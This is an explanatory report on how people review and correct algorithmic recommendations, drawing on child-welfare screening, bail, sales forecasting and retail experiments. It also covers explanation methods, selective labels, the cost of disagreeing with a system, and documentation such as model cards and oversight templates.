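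The attribution would look the same if the model predicted further calls to the hotline instead of removals, so it does not help a reviewer who misunderstands what the model predicts. It also does not show whether the score is right, because the contributions always add up to the score on the screen. When the AFST's database queries returned false zeros, the contributions would have added up to a wrong score. The attribution explains the 30 percent but not the policy that turns the 30 percent into a recommendation, and it does not show how earlier corrections turned out.

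Some systems instead show similar past cases and their outcomes. The screen might show that three of the ten families most like this one had a child removed within two years. This makes clear what the system is predicting, and the mixed outcomes show that the forecast is uncertain. But software can only match families on recorded facts, so the ten may differ from this family in the very thing that worries the caller. Their outcomes also depended on what staff did at the time. If a child stayed at home because an investigator arranged help, that is no reason to close a similar report today.

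A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the result. Suppose the hotline investigates when the estimate is 25 percent or more. The screen might show that with four earlier reports instead of six, the estimate would have been 24 percent and the recommendation to close the report. A screener who knows that three of the six reports concerned the same incident can see that the recommendation depends on duplicates. She also learns that there is a cutoff, though not why the organisation chose it. But the explanation varies only the model's inputs, so it can't show what difference the mother's drinking would make, because that isn't one of them.

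### What hotline staff made of the ideas

During their visits to the Allegheny hotline, Kawakami and colleagues also asked staff about explanations of these kinds. They interviewed twelve call screeners and supervisors about ten ideas for redesigning the AFST's screen for *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022). The interviews were during working hours, so most people discussed only some of the ideas.

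| Idea | People who discussed it | People who expected it to help at least somewhat |
|---|---|---|
| Factors the score used, beside factors it could not use | 8 | 6 |
| Factors the worker may have overlooked | 7 | 6 |
| Outcomes of similar past cases | 9 | 6 |
| Removing or adding inputs to see the score change | 8 | 8 |

Staff wanted more detail than a list of factors usually provides. One screener objected that "the mother's fourth referral" meant little without the contents of the reports, because all four might concern one incident or come from people reporting each other in retaliation. She would judge the families in these cases quite differently, even though the number of referrals would be the same.

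The most popular idea was being able to change the inputs. Kawakami and colleagues had intended this partly to help people understand the score, but staff also saw it as a way to correct the score. A supervisor gave the example of a father who went to jail ten years ago and has since become a productive citizen. She wanted to balance out the old record.

Deleting the jail record might go too far, however. In the three-input example, it lowers the average estimate from 30 percent to 13, as if the screener knew nothing about the father. She knows that he went to jail and has done well for ten years, so the right estimate may lie between the two. Two screeners worried that leaving things out might introduce bias. Staff suggested showing supervisors both the original and the altered score, with a written reason for the change.

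Staff disagreed more sharply about showing similar cases. Some thought these would make decisions more consistent, while others feared they would entrench past biases. One supervisor rejected the idea: "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case."

Reactions to displays of uncertainty were also mixed. When the researchers showed a curve of possible scores, two supervisors said they would just read the score at the peak and ignore the rest. A list of what made a case unusual was more popular. One screener recalled a child with serious behavioural-health problems who got a low score, apparently because the child's services were in another county and the records were missing from the data. A warning about missing records could have helped her judge when the score was likely to be wrong.

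The screener also wanted the screen to highlight only unusual factors that had affected the score, because staff have already read the file and formed a view by the time they run the AFST. Kawakami and colleagues did not test whether any of the designs improved decisions.

### Explanations compared with a confidence figure

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out that early experiments, in which explanations seemed to make people's decisions more accurate, used AI systems that were much better at the task than the people were. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 percent of the time, the AI 87 percent, and people given the AI's advice with explanations about 75 percent. Anything that makes people agree with such a system more often will raise their accuracy, even a bad explanation. The experiments did not achieve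 complementary performance, in which a person and a system together do better than either does alone.

Research on transparent models, whose workings people can inspect directly, found the same problem. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict house prices with several statistical models. According to figures quoted by Bansal and colleagues, people's average error was $331,000 without a model and $232,000 with one, while the model's own error was $200,000. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, cite the experiment as evidence that people decide no better with a transparent model than with an opaque one that has an explanation added. Kawakami and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations encouraged people to rely on an algorithm despite large errors that they might otherwise have noticed.

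Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each had a fair chance of improving on the other. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was correct on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the LSAT questions. People who judged reviews could earn an extra bonus for more than 90 percent accuracy, which they couldn't reach just by following the AI.

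Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the recommended answer, or the words that supported each of the two answers. A third version highlighted the words for the second answer only when the AI was less confident. For the LSAT, the researchers wrote short arguments for the answers. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

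People helped by the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent, but people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89 percent. People who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer reached 88 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing just the recommendation and confidence on any of the three tasks.

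On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages don't show. For example, if a beer review opens with praise but ends in disappointment, and the AI calls it positive and highlights the opening, a hurried reader may never reach the ending. Showing the arguments for both answers made people less likely to follow the AI when its confidence was low, but did not significantly improve their final accuracy.

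The exception was book reviews, where people who saw the AI's explanation did about 5 percent better when it was wrong than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on this task were obvious to people, who may have learned to rely on it less. The experiment therefore shows that explanations can make people more likely to agree with the AI when it is wrong, but not that they always do.

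On the LSAT questions, 63 percent of participants who saw the adaptive explanations said the AI's assistance helped, compared with 45 percent of those who saw only its confidence. But the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, cite a meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) suggesting that explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in most experiments. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI systems together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. This second finding concerns joint performance in general, so it does not isolate the effect of explanations.

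### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that explanations so often fail because they improve a decision only to the extent that they help the person verify the answer. In one of their examples, an AI system claims that a maze has a way out and draws the route. Finding a route can take a long search, but the person can quickly follow the drawn one and see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm the claim but not refute it, because the maze may still have a way out even if the drawn route is faulty.

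If people can verify answers, even a poor system can help. Suppose an AI system puts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10 percent of the time, but its explanations always let people recognise when it is right. Someone who is right 80 percent of the time alone can accept those answers and work out the rest, reaching

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, or 82 percent

Someone who is right half the time alone would reach 55 percent. Neither has to decide how much to trust the system in general.

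The same kind of explanation can let a reviewer verify the answer in one task but not in another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia shows where Albert Einstein was born, but a highlighted sentence from a film review can't establish whether the critic liked the film, because the next paragraph may say the opposite. Feature attributions don't let a reviewer verify the answer either, since an AI system can be wrong for a reason that looks sensible or right even when its reason looks odd. A reviewer who correctly rejects the system's reasoning still has to work out the answer herself.

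Fok and Weld support their theory with 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that explanations let people verify the AI's recommendations in five, and all five achieved complementary performance. Twenty-one of the other 24 did not. In the remaining three, people could achieve it using only the AI's recommendations and confidence.

The pattern is striking, but it is not an independent test, because Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results were known. Their sorting is also open to dispute. They class the LSAT explanations as not allowing verification, although an LSAT question has one correct answer, which a good argument should be able to establish. One of their five successes is a trivia experiment that Bansal and colleagues, a team that included both Fok and Weld, had listed among the studies without complementary performance. A better test would classify the explanations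 before anyone saw the results, then compare checkable and uncheckable explanations on the same task.

A two-year forecast about a child leaves little to verify at the time of the decision. For such tasks, Fok and Weld also question the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is that people follow right recommendations and correct wrong ones. Two loan applicants might have identical files and receive the same recommendation, but one repays and the other defaults. By that definition, a lender who followed the recommendation both times relied on it appropriately only once. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the person relied on their own judgment or the recommendation, whichever was more likely to be right given what was known at the time.

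A screener may still be able to check the facts behind a forecast. An explanation that shows the number of earlier reports and links to them would let her check that input quickly, though this would help less than checking the forecast itself.

### When the highlighted words point to gender

Explanations can also prompt people to correct for unfairness. Schoeffer and colleagues tested this on 600 people recruited online, who read 14 short biographies and decided whether each described a professor or a teacher. An AI system recommended an answer for each one, and was right about eight and wrong about six. All six errors followed gender stereotypes. The system labeled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

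The researchers trained two models that gave the same recommendations for these 14 people but relied on different words. One used job-related words such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", while the other used words associated with gender, such as pronouns, "husband", "wife" and, less obviously, "dance". One group saw the job-related words highlighted, one saw the gendered words highlighted, and one saw no explanation. Since the recommendations were identical, any difference between the groups came from the explanations or from chance.

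People who saw gendered words overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often than people who saw job-related words, according to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas. But they were no better at picking out the AI's mistakes. They were more likely to reject "teacher" for a woman whether or not she was a teacher, while people who saw job-related words were less likely to reject "professor" for a man who was really a teacher. Accuracy was 59.5 percent without explanations, 56.9 percent with job-related words and 58.0 percent with gendered ones, and these differences could be due to chance.

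The decisions nevertheless became more equal by one common measure. Without explanations, people mistook 41.3 percent of the women professors for teachers and 21.9 percent of the men, a gap of about 19 percentage points. Gendered highlights reduced this gap to 9.7 points, because people made this mistake less often about women and more often about men. The gap in the opposite mistake, taking teachers for professors, also narrowed. Job-related highlights widened both gaps.

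Whether that makes the decisions fairer depends on the organisation's aim. The gendered explanation helped spread errors more equally between women and men, but it did not help reviewers find the people the AI had misjudged. Schoeffer and colleagues found that people who thought the AI unfair overrode it more often, but that the ratio of good to bad overrides stayed about the same.

Participants rated the model with the job-related explanation as fairer (3.53 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.54), although it made the same stereotyped errors. The absence of gendered words from an explanation is therefore weak evidence that a system treats women and men alike. An organisation could even make a biased system look fair by choosing which words the explanation highlights.

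In the more recent *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 people without professional experience decided whether to grant parole. Each person made decisions without AI, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a picture warning them directly of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers assigned each criminal history to both Black and white men and women, so the histories could not justify treating the groups differently.

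With the bias display, participants made decisions with significantly less ethnic and sex bias than when they worked alone, and they performed better on the task. But much of the gain in fairness may have come from the recommendations, which the researchers had balanced. Adding the display to balanced recommendations improved fairness only marginally. The bias figures came from a random number generator, so the experiment shows that a warning can affect decisions, but not that reviewers can use a true measure of bias to find the recommendations that bias has distorted.

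### Explaining only what the reviewer lacks

The Allegheny screener who wanted to see only unusual factors was asking for information that would add to her own judgement. Guo and colleagues propose a way to measure this. They call any piece of information a signal, whether it is a fact in the file, an AI's prediction or a person's earlier decision. The value of a signal V over existing decisions D is

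value of V over D = R(D and V) − R(D)

R is the best average result an ideal decision-maker could achieve with the information in brackets. This decision-maker knows how often each outcome follows each combination of signals and always chooses the best action. The method treats past decisions as information because they reflect whatever the reviewers noticed, even if nobody wrote it down.

In an invented example, before seeing a score, hotline reviewers record whether each of 200 calls worries them. Later events show which children were in danger. The system can also use service records from other counties, but the reviewers cannot see those records.

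| Reviewer's impression | Services in another county | Reports | Children in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | Yes | 20 | 11 |
| Worried | No | 80 | 49 |
| Calm | Yes | 20 | 14 |
| Calm | No | 80 | 16 |

If reviewers have only their impressions, the best rule is to investigate when a call worries them. This gives the right decision for 60 of the 100 worrying calls and 70 of the 100 calm ones, or 130 in all. If they also have the records, the best rule is to also investigate the 20 calm calls about families with services elsewhere. This gives the right decision for 14 of those 20 instead of 6, so the records add eight right decisions, for a total of 138 out of 200.

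Suppose the number of earlier reports is a better predictor on its own, but the reviewers have already taken it into account. Among the calls that worry them, 60 percent of the children are in danger, whether the family has many earlier reports or few. Among the calls that don't, 30 percent are in danger either way. An ideal decision-maker who already knows the reviewers' impressions gains nothing from the number of reports. A feature attribution could still rank that number first, because it measures how much each input moved the score, not how much the input adds to what the reviewer already knows.

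An analyst trains one model to predict the outcome from past decisions and another to predict it from those decisions and the signal. For each case, the analyst finds the best action according to each model, then compares the average results. The same method can measure what the decisions add to the signal. Guo and colleagues used it to compare radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays with five AI models. In all five comparisons, the reports and the model each added information that the other lacked.

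They also applied it to an existing experiment on detecting deepfakes, which are videos altered or generated by AI. The AI's predictions contained about 65 percent of the total possible information value, compared with about 15 percent for people's own judgements. After people had seen the AI's predictions, their judgements contained only about 30 percent, so they didn't use most of the information the AI could have added.

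Guo and colleagues turned this measure into an explanation using the averaging method from the three-input example, but they divided up the prediction's added value to people instead of the prediction itself. They tested the result on 421 people in the United States, who each priced 12 houses without help and then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's predictions. The researchers labeled two of the six features "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so participants could see the values but could hardly interpret them.

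One AI model used all six features, and another used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first model's data so that both had an average error of about 14 percent. Some participants saw only the predictions, some also saw ordinary SHAP values, and some also saw SHAP values with highlights on the features that gave the prediction substantial added value.

| What people saw with the six-feature model | Fall in average error, in percentage points |
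|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.96 |
| Prediction and SHAP values | 5.88 |
| Prediction, SHAP values and highlights | 6.94 |

Ordinary feature attributions again made no clear difference, but the highlights reduced the error by about one point more. With the other model, which had less to add, error fell by only 5.31 points when people saw the highlights, compared with an average of 5.96 points across all three displays. The highlights may therefore have done some harm where there was little to point out.

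The experiment's design favoured the new explanation, because the researchers had created a gap in people's understanding that the six-feature model could fill. They also needed a separate set of unaided human estimates to calculate the highlights, and a hotline would have to collect such estimates before it could use the method. Participants had no facts that the model lacked, but a screener often has some. Highlights that draw her attention to what the system can add might lead her to give less weight to what only the caller has told her.

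## Missing feedback and the cost of disagreeing

An explanation of a score cannot show a reviewer how her earlier corrections turned out. At a child-protection hotline, the outcome that the score predicts may be two years away. If a screener sends someone to a family, other staff handle the visit and everything after it, and they may never tell her what happened. If she closes the report, nobody visits the family, so there may be no result for her to learn from.

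That last difficulty is the selective labels problem, which also kept the court from learning how detained defendants would have behaved if released. It misleads reviewers as well as analysts, because the errors a reviewer hears about are not representative of all the errors she makes.

### What a screener learns from 100 reports

In an invented example, a screener handles 100 reports in a year, and 31 of them concern a child in danger. She follows the system's recommendation on 80 and corrects it on 20. Investigators always tell her what they found, though many reviewers can't count on this feedback.

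| System recommended | Screener's decision | Reports | Children in danger | What she hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | 30 | 18 | 18 children found, 12 needless visits |
| Investigate | Close | 10 | 5 | Nothing |
| Close | Investigate | 10 | 3 | 3 children found, 7 needless visits |
| Close | Close | 50 | 5 | Nothing |

She hears about 19 needless visits but about none of the ten children she left in danger. She will learn of them only if someone calls again and she happens to hear about it.

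Her better corrections look to her like the worse ones. Of the ten reports she investigated against the system's advice, seven came to nothing, while none of the ten she closed against its advice has caused any trouble. She may well conclude that she is good at spotting harmless families and should stop investigating on hunches.

In fact, half of the reports she closed against advice concerned a child in danger, not much less than the 60 percent among reports where she accepted the advice to visit. Her hunches were much better. The reports she chose to visit against advice had a 30 percent rate of danger, compared with 10 percent among the other reports marked for closing. If a needless visit counts as one point and missing a child in danger counts as three, then for every ten reports her hunches gained 9 points by finding three children in danger and lost 7 through needless visits. For every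 ten reports she closed against advice, she saved 5 points by avoiding needless visits and lost 15 by missing five children in danger.

She may also decide that the system recommends too many visits, because 12 of the 30 recommended visits she approved were needless. If she closes more reports next year, she will hear about fewer errors and seem to be improving.

In other settings, the decision keeps reviewers from seeing the opposite mistake. A judge hears about the releases that went wrong but not about needless detentions, so her experience pushes her towards detention. In hiring, as McLaughlin and Spiess point out, nobody observes how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

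An organisation can get the missing feedback by investigating a random sample of the reports that staff would have closed. If it investigated one in five of this screener's 60 closed reports, it would make 12 visits and find about two children in danger, too few to judge her by. By pooling visits across a whole office, it could find that reports closed against advice are five times as likely to involve danger as other closed reports. But investigations intrude on families, so a county may prefer to follow closed cases through other records, as Grimon and Mills did with hospital admissions.

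### Sales forecasts

A planner who changes a sales forecast can much more easily find out whether she was right. Next month's sales figure is available whether or not she changed the forecast, and anyone can compare it with both the original forecast and her revision. The main exception is a product that sells out, because sales then understate demand.

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared over 60,000 forecasts at four supply-chain companies with the sales that followed. On average, planners' changes made the forecasts more accurate at three of the four companies. Larger changes tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests a general bias towards optimism.

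The team's working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives detailed results for 66,068 forecasts. Three of the companies were manufacturers that forecast monthly and changed between 61 and 92 percent of the software's forecasts. The fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly and changed 8 percent in one product group and 14 percent in another. In the table, a small change is one below the median size of changes in the same direction.

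| | Median error of the software's forecast | Median error after the change | Small changes in the right direction | Large changes in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 20.2% | 17.6% | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 20.7% | 15.7% | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, upward | 21.2% | 43.2% | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, downward | 25.0% | 20.9% | 77% | 82% |

The retailer's planners' reasons for making small increases were less reliable than a coin toss. The manufacturers' planners improved the typical forecast they raised, but some of their increases were so inaccurate that the mean error rose from 29.1 to 39.6 percent.

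About a third of upward changes at both kinds of company went in the right direction but too far. Suppose the software forecasts 1,000 units without accounting for a promotion that a planner knows will add 100. If she raises the forecast to 1,250, the error grows from 100 units to 150, even though she was right to raise it.

Fildes and colleagues treat a small change as a sign that the planner's information was weak. They also review experiments in which people saw patterns in random variation and adjusted forecasts without special knowledge of what was coming. These findings suggest that a planner with only a vague reason for a change should leave the forecast alone. The retailer's planners had some excuse, however, because their software forecast poorly. Repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate than either the software's forecasts or the planners' adjusted ones,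 so some of their changes may have been attempts to repair a bad forecast.

Planners did not reliably improve when they saw outcomes quickly. After a manufacturer's planners changed a forecast in the wrong direction, 33.0 percent of their changes in the next period were also in the wrong direction, compared with 31.6 percent of all their changes. Fildes and colleagues used the first figure to rule out the idea that planners had merely been a month early. Comparing the two figures also gives no sign that planners were more careful after a recent failure. Planners in every company failed to make full use of past sales and errors, though the latest sales figures were still provisional when they made the next forecast.

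Other results are less favourable to planners. Franses and Legerstee (2010), in *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?*, studied experts in 35 countries who adjusted forecasts for individual pharmaceutical products (SKUs). The experts' forecasts were at best as good as the model's and more often worse, because the experts gave their own contribution too much weight. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, note that published studies have differed in their questions and methods, and bring together publicly available data to address this.

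### From accuracy to profit

A more accurate forecast is useful only if it leads to better decisions. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) measured profit directly at a car parts retailer. The retailer's software recommended removing particular products from particular stores, and merchants could override it. For each product, the experiment applied the software's recommendation in a random set of stores and the merchants' decision in the rest. This avoided the selective-labels problem, where a merchant who keeps a product never sees what removing it would have earned.

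The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent because losses on mature and declining products outweighed the gains on growth-stage ones. A merchant who knew this pattern could have kept the useful overrides and dropped the rest.

A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants change the sales forecast that fed into an inventory algorithm, and compared this with full automation. The merchants' changes raised profit by 4.92 percent on average.

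One possible reason is that these merchants supplied information and let the algorithm decide how much to stock, whereas the merchants in the earlier experiment replaced the software's decision with their own. No one tested the two arrangements against each other, so this is a guess. In both experiments, merchants helped most clearly with growth products.

The merchants' changes benefited some products much more than others, according to Kesavan and colleagues' online appendix, which covers 24 merchants and 17,476 products. The tenth of products with the highest gross margins accounted for about 66 percent of the total gain in profit, and the top fifth for 97 percent. In some of the lower-margin groups, the changes slightly reduced profit. Yet among established products, merchants changed the forecasts for almost as large a share of low-margin products (79 percent) as of high-margin ones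 (82 percent).

The appendix also gives a condition for a correction to reduce the scatter of forecast errors. Let ε be the algorithm's error and η the merchant's change. Then

variance of the new error = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

Merchants' changes add variance of their own, var(η). Their covariance with the forecast errors, cov(ε, η), is negative when merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The variance of the errors falls only if this covariance is below −½ var(η), so merchants whose changes contain real information can still make forecasts worse. In this experiment, the changes added about 2,361 to the variance and the covariance term removed about 4,130, a net reduction of 1,768. Kesavan and colleagues caution that better forecasts do not necessarily mean higher profit.

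### How far this applies to public decisions

Like caseworkers, merchants and planners know things the software doesn't, make both good and bad corrections, and sometimes have aims besides accuracy. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1994 study in which 92 percent of the forecasters at a multinational company thought organisational politics influenced their forecasts.

A retailer can measure the effect of a correction in money, and can randomly apply the software's choice in some stores without wronging anyone. A county can't experiment on families so freely, and no single figure captures its several aims. A planner also forecasts the same product every month, while a screener may see a family only once. The retail results show that even experienced people with private information need to be selective about corrections, but because of these differences, the percentages don't measure how well screeners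 or judges perform.

### Showing reviewers their own record

Legerstee and Franses (2014), in *Do Experts' SKU Forecasts Improve after Feedback?*, studied what happened when a company gave expert forecasters feedback on their behaviour. The 21 experts, each in a different country, forecast monthly sales of pharmaceutical products. For a year the researchers compared the experts' forecasts with those of an automated program. In September 2007 the experts received the feedback, along with training on how the program worked. Over the next three months, they departed less from the program's forecasts and their accuracy improved substantially.

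This is encouraging, but every expert received the feedback and the training together. The training alone may have been responsible, since it covered the program the experts had been correcting. There was also no comparison group, so the change might have happened over the three months anyway. An older experiment by Lim and O'Connor (1995), which Fildes and colleagues describe, had a less encouraging result. People kept adjusting forecasts even though a display showed them that their adjustments were making the forecasts less accurate and costing them money.

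How reviewers learn the results of their past corrections probably matters. Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin (2016), in *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?*, note that poker players change how they play after winning or losing a large sum on a single hand. A reviewer who hears only about her worst failure might react in the same way. A summary of many corrections, sorted by type, would put that failure in proportion and could show a merchant, for example, that her changes help with new products but hurt with old ones.

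Such a summary could mislead a screener if it included only the outcomes on file. In the example with 100 reports, it would list seven failed hunches and no failed closures, which would give the false lesson official backing. Before producing one, the organisation would have to find out what happened to a fair sample of the closed cases.

### When disagreeing has a price

A reviewer may follow a recommendation she knows is wrong. If she departs from it and something goes badly, she may have to explain herself to a supervisor, a court or a newspaper, whereas if she follows it, she can blame the system for the same outcome.

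McLaughlin and Spiess model this by adding to the decision rule for bail, in which c₁ is the cost of a needless jailing and c₂ that of a release that ends in an offence. The judge now suffers an extra cost when she makes an error against the recommendation: Δ₁ if she wrongly jails someone the system would have released, and Δ₂ if she wrongly releases someone it would have jailed. The organisation does not share these extra costs. They change the risk above which she jails a defendant:

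- If the system recommends jail, the threshold is c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ₂).
- If the system recommends release, it is (c₁ + Δ₁) / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ₁).

If c₁ is 2 and c₂ is 3, the organisation wants her to jail anyone whose risk is above 40 percent. Suppose Δ₁ is 1 and Δ₂ is 5. She jails defendants whose risk is above 20 percent when the system recommends jail, and above 50 percent when it recommends release. The recommendation has become a default, and it changes her decision even when it contains no new information about the defendant.

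The two extra costs are unlikely to be equal. As McLaughlin and Spiess observe, a judge who needlessly jails someone may face no scrutiny, because the mistake stays hidden. Selective labels therefore deprive the judge of feedback on her detentions and also make detention the safer choice for her career.

The penalty can also come from the judge's own aversion to losses, even if no employer or anyone else holds her to account. McLaughlin and Spiess derive it this way from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. If the judge compares each result with what would have happened had she followed the system, and feels losses twice as strongly as gains, then Δ₁ equals c₁ and Δ₂ equals c₂. In the example, her thresholds become 25 and 57 percent.

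### Why a blank screen can help

Suppose the system puts the risk at 42 percent for each of 100 defendants, and recommends jail for all of them because 42 is just above its threshold of 40. After the hearings, the judge correctly believes that 50 of them have a 30 percent risk and the other 50 a 54 percent risk. She should release the first group, because their risk is below 40 percent. But when the system recommends jail, she releases only defendants whose risk is below 20 percent, so she jails everyone.

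| | Defendants jailed | Cost of needless jailing | Cost of new offences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System recommends jail | 100 | 58 × 2 = 116 | 0 | 116 |
| System shows nothing | 50 | 23 × 2 = 46 | 15 × 3 = 45 | 91 |

When the screen is blank, she has no recommendation to defy, so she returns to the 40 percent threshold. Her estimates hardly change if she knows that the screen goes blank only when the system's figure is close to 40. Withholding the recommendation saves the organisation 25 points.

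Withholding the system's risk score makes the most sense when the score is near the cutoff. There it adds little information, but the penalty for disagreeing with it still distorts the reviewer's decision. If the system put the risk at 85 percent, hiding the score could lead her to release someone dangerous. When a reviewer faces no penalty for disagreeing, withholding the score can only make decisions worse.

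If a system displays only "jail" or "release", adding "don't know" gives the judge more information, because she learns which cases are close. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, if the judge faces no penalty for either decision after a "don't know", a designer can always choose when to give that answer so that the final decisions are at least as good as those of the judge alone and those of the system alone. Without that option, showing a recommendation can lead to worse decisions than showing none. They also show that, when only one of the two recommendations carries a penalty for rejecting it, the designer should generally give that recommendation less often.

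These results are mathematical, and the extra penalties in the example are invented. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the judge and the organisation agree on everything except the penalty for disagreeing with a recommendation. Where they disagree about other things, a penalty can improve decisions by the organisation's standard. Allegheny County's default for high scores made closing a report harder, and it coincided with a narrower racial gap in investigations.

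### Recommendations designed for the person who receives them

To decide how often an algorithm should withhold its recommendation, a designer would have to know how strongly people are discouraged from disagreeing with it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, avoid this by considering only what a person would do in each case with a recommendation to act, a recommendation not to act, or no recommendation. They assume that a recommendation never pushes anyone towards the opposite decision. A person's decision then depends on what she would decide unaided and whether she would comply.

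Under this approach, a recommendation helps only when it changes a wrong decision into a right one, so a correct recommendation adds nothing if the person would have made the same decision anyway or will ignore it. A designer who has records of unaided decisions can therefore train the system on the mistakes people made, assuming that people are more likely to comply where they decide badly. The designer still needs to know which decisions were mistakes, so selective labels remain an obstacle.

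McLaughlin and Spiess tested the approach online with a hypothetical hiring task. Each participant made 25 decisions with help from one of several recommendation algorithms, assigned at random. Participants did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people would follow recommendations only when uncertain. They outperformed both people without help and the best algorithm alone. A manager hiring for a real firm would have more to lose by disagreeing, and might follow recommendations less selectively.

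### Telling a price from a gap in knowledge

A judge may agree with a system too often because she does not know what its score includes, or because she fears the newspapers will blame her for disagreeing. A list of the score's inputs could help with the first problem, but she would need protection from blame for the second. An organisation could distinguish the two causes by changing one condition at a time.

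| What the organisation changes or observes | If reviewers lack information | If disagreeing is costly |
|---|---|---|
| It gives reviewers the missing facts and keeps the same consequences for departing | Their corrections change | Their corrections stay much the same |
| It stops requiring approval or written reasons and tells them nothing new | Their corrections stay much the same | They depart more often |
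| It shows the same score with and without a recommended action | Their decisions are the same | Their decisions move towards the recommendation |
| It asks for a confidential estimate of the risk before each decision | The estimate is inaccurate | The estimate is sound, but the decision doesn't follow from it |

The third test works only if reviewers see the score and already know the rule that turns it into a recommendation. In Virginia, the drop in jail sentences just below the cutoff looks like the effect of a default, but it could also reflect information, because a judge who read only the box on the cover sheet still learned something from the tick. In the last test, reviewers might skew their estimates to justify what they plan to do.

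Existing evidence suggests that a penalty for disagreeing can explain only some of reviewers' mistakes. In the McLaughlin and Spiess model, the reviewer estimates the risk correctly and departs from a recommendation only when her evidence is strong enough to outweigh the penalty. She makes too few corrections, but the ones she makes are good on average. In contrast, most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied chose their overrides no better than chance, and the retailer's planners made many small increases that were in the wrong direction. These reviewers were willing to disagree but did not know when they should. The judges in Albright's bail study fit the penalty explanation much better, since they followed lenient recommendations that may have shielded them from blame.

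## Supplying the information: documents, training and legal duties

When reviewers lack information and are not just afraid to disagree, the organisation has to make sure the information reaches them. Publishing it is not enough. Allegheny County's technical documentation was publicly available online while its screeners were betting on scores to work out how the AFST behaved.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general framework for human oversight, in which a person can spot a problem with a system only if the relevant information is available and she notices it and interprets it correctly. A list of inputs on a county website is barely available to a screener in the middle of a call. Even if the list is on her screen, she may overlook it, or read "allegation" and wrongly conclude that the model receives everything the caller said. Documents and legal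 duties deal mostly with availability.

### Documents and their intended readers

The best-known format is the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. It is a short document that developers publish with a model, covering the model's intended uses, data and performance on different groups of people. Developers, buyers, policymakers and the public may all read it. A county can learn from a card where a model is weak, but the card can't include the cutoff that the county later sets for the score.

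In 2020, Sendak and colleagues at Duke University designed a one-page "Model Facts" label for clinicians, using a sepsis prediction model as their example. The label gives the model's predicted outcome and time span, intended patients, data source, measured performance, and directions for use, along with warnings about when not to use it. It is the only one of the four documents below written mainly for the reviewer.

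| Document | Main readers | What it covers | What its designers have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Developers, buyers, policymakers, the public | Data, intended use, performance by group | Filled-in examples |
| Model Facts label | Clinicians | Data sources, outcome and time span, performance, warnings | A filled-in example |
| Instructions for use under the EU AI Act | Deploying organisations | Purpose, accuracy, conditions that reduce it, some facts about data | Nothing yet, because the duty does not apply until late 2027 |
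| Oversight template by Gaube and colleagues | Developers, deploying organisations, auditors, regulators, researchers | Inputs and outputs, goals, known failures, roles, decision rules | A feasibility trial in four fields |

The template has the broadest scope. One part describes the task, the AI system, its users and the organisation around them. Another describes the oversight, including who does it, what authority they have and which tools they use. The last part sets out the process, from the signals people monitor to the ways they can intervene.

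Gaube and colleagues recommend completing the oversight parts of the template separately for at least three layers. In their radiology example, a radiologist corrects the report on one patient, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many patients, and a governance committee can restrict the system to certain groups of patients. Separate layers are useful because some errors, such as the AFST's false zeros, are easier to spot across many cases than in a single one. The template would prompt an organisation to decide in advance how the screener reports an odd score and how she learns of the analyst's findings.

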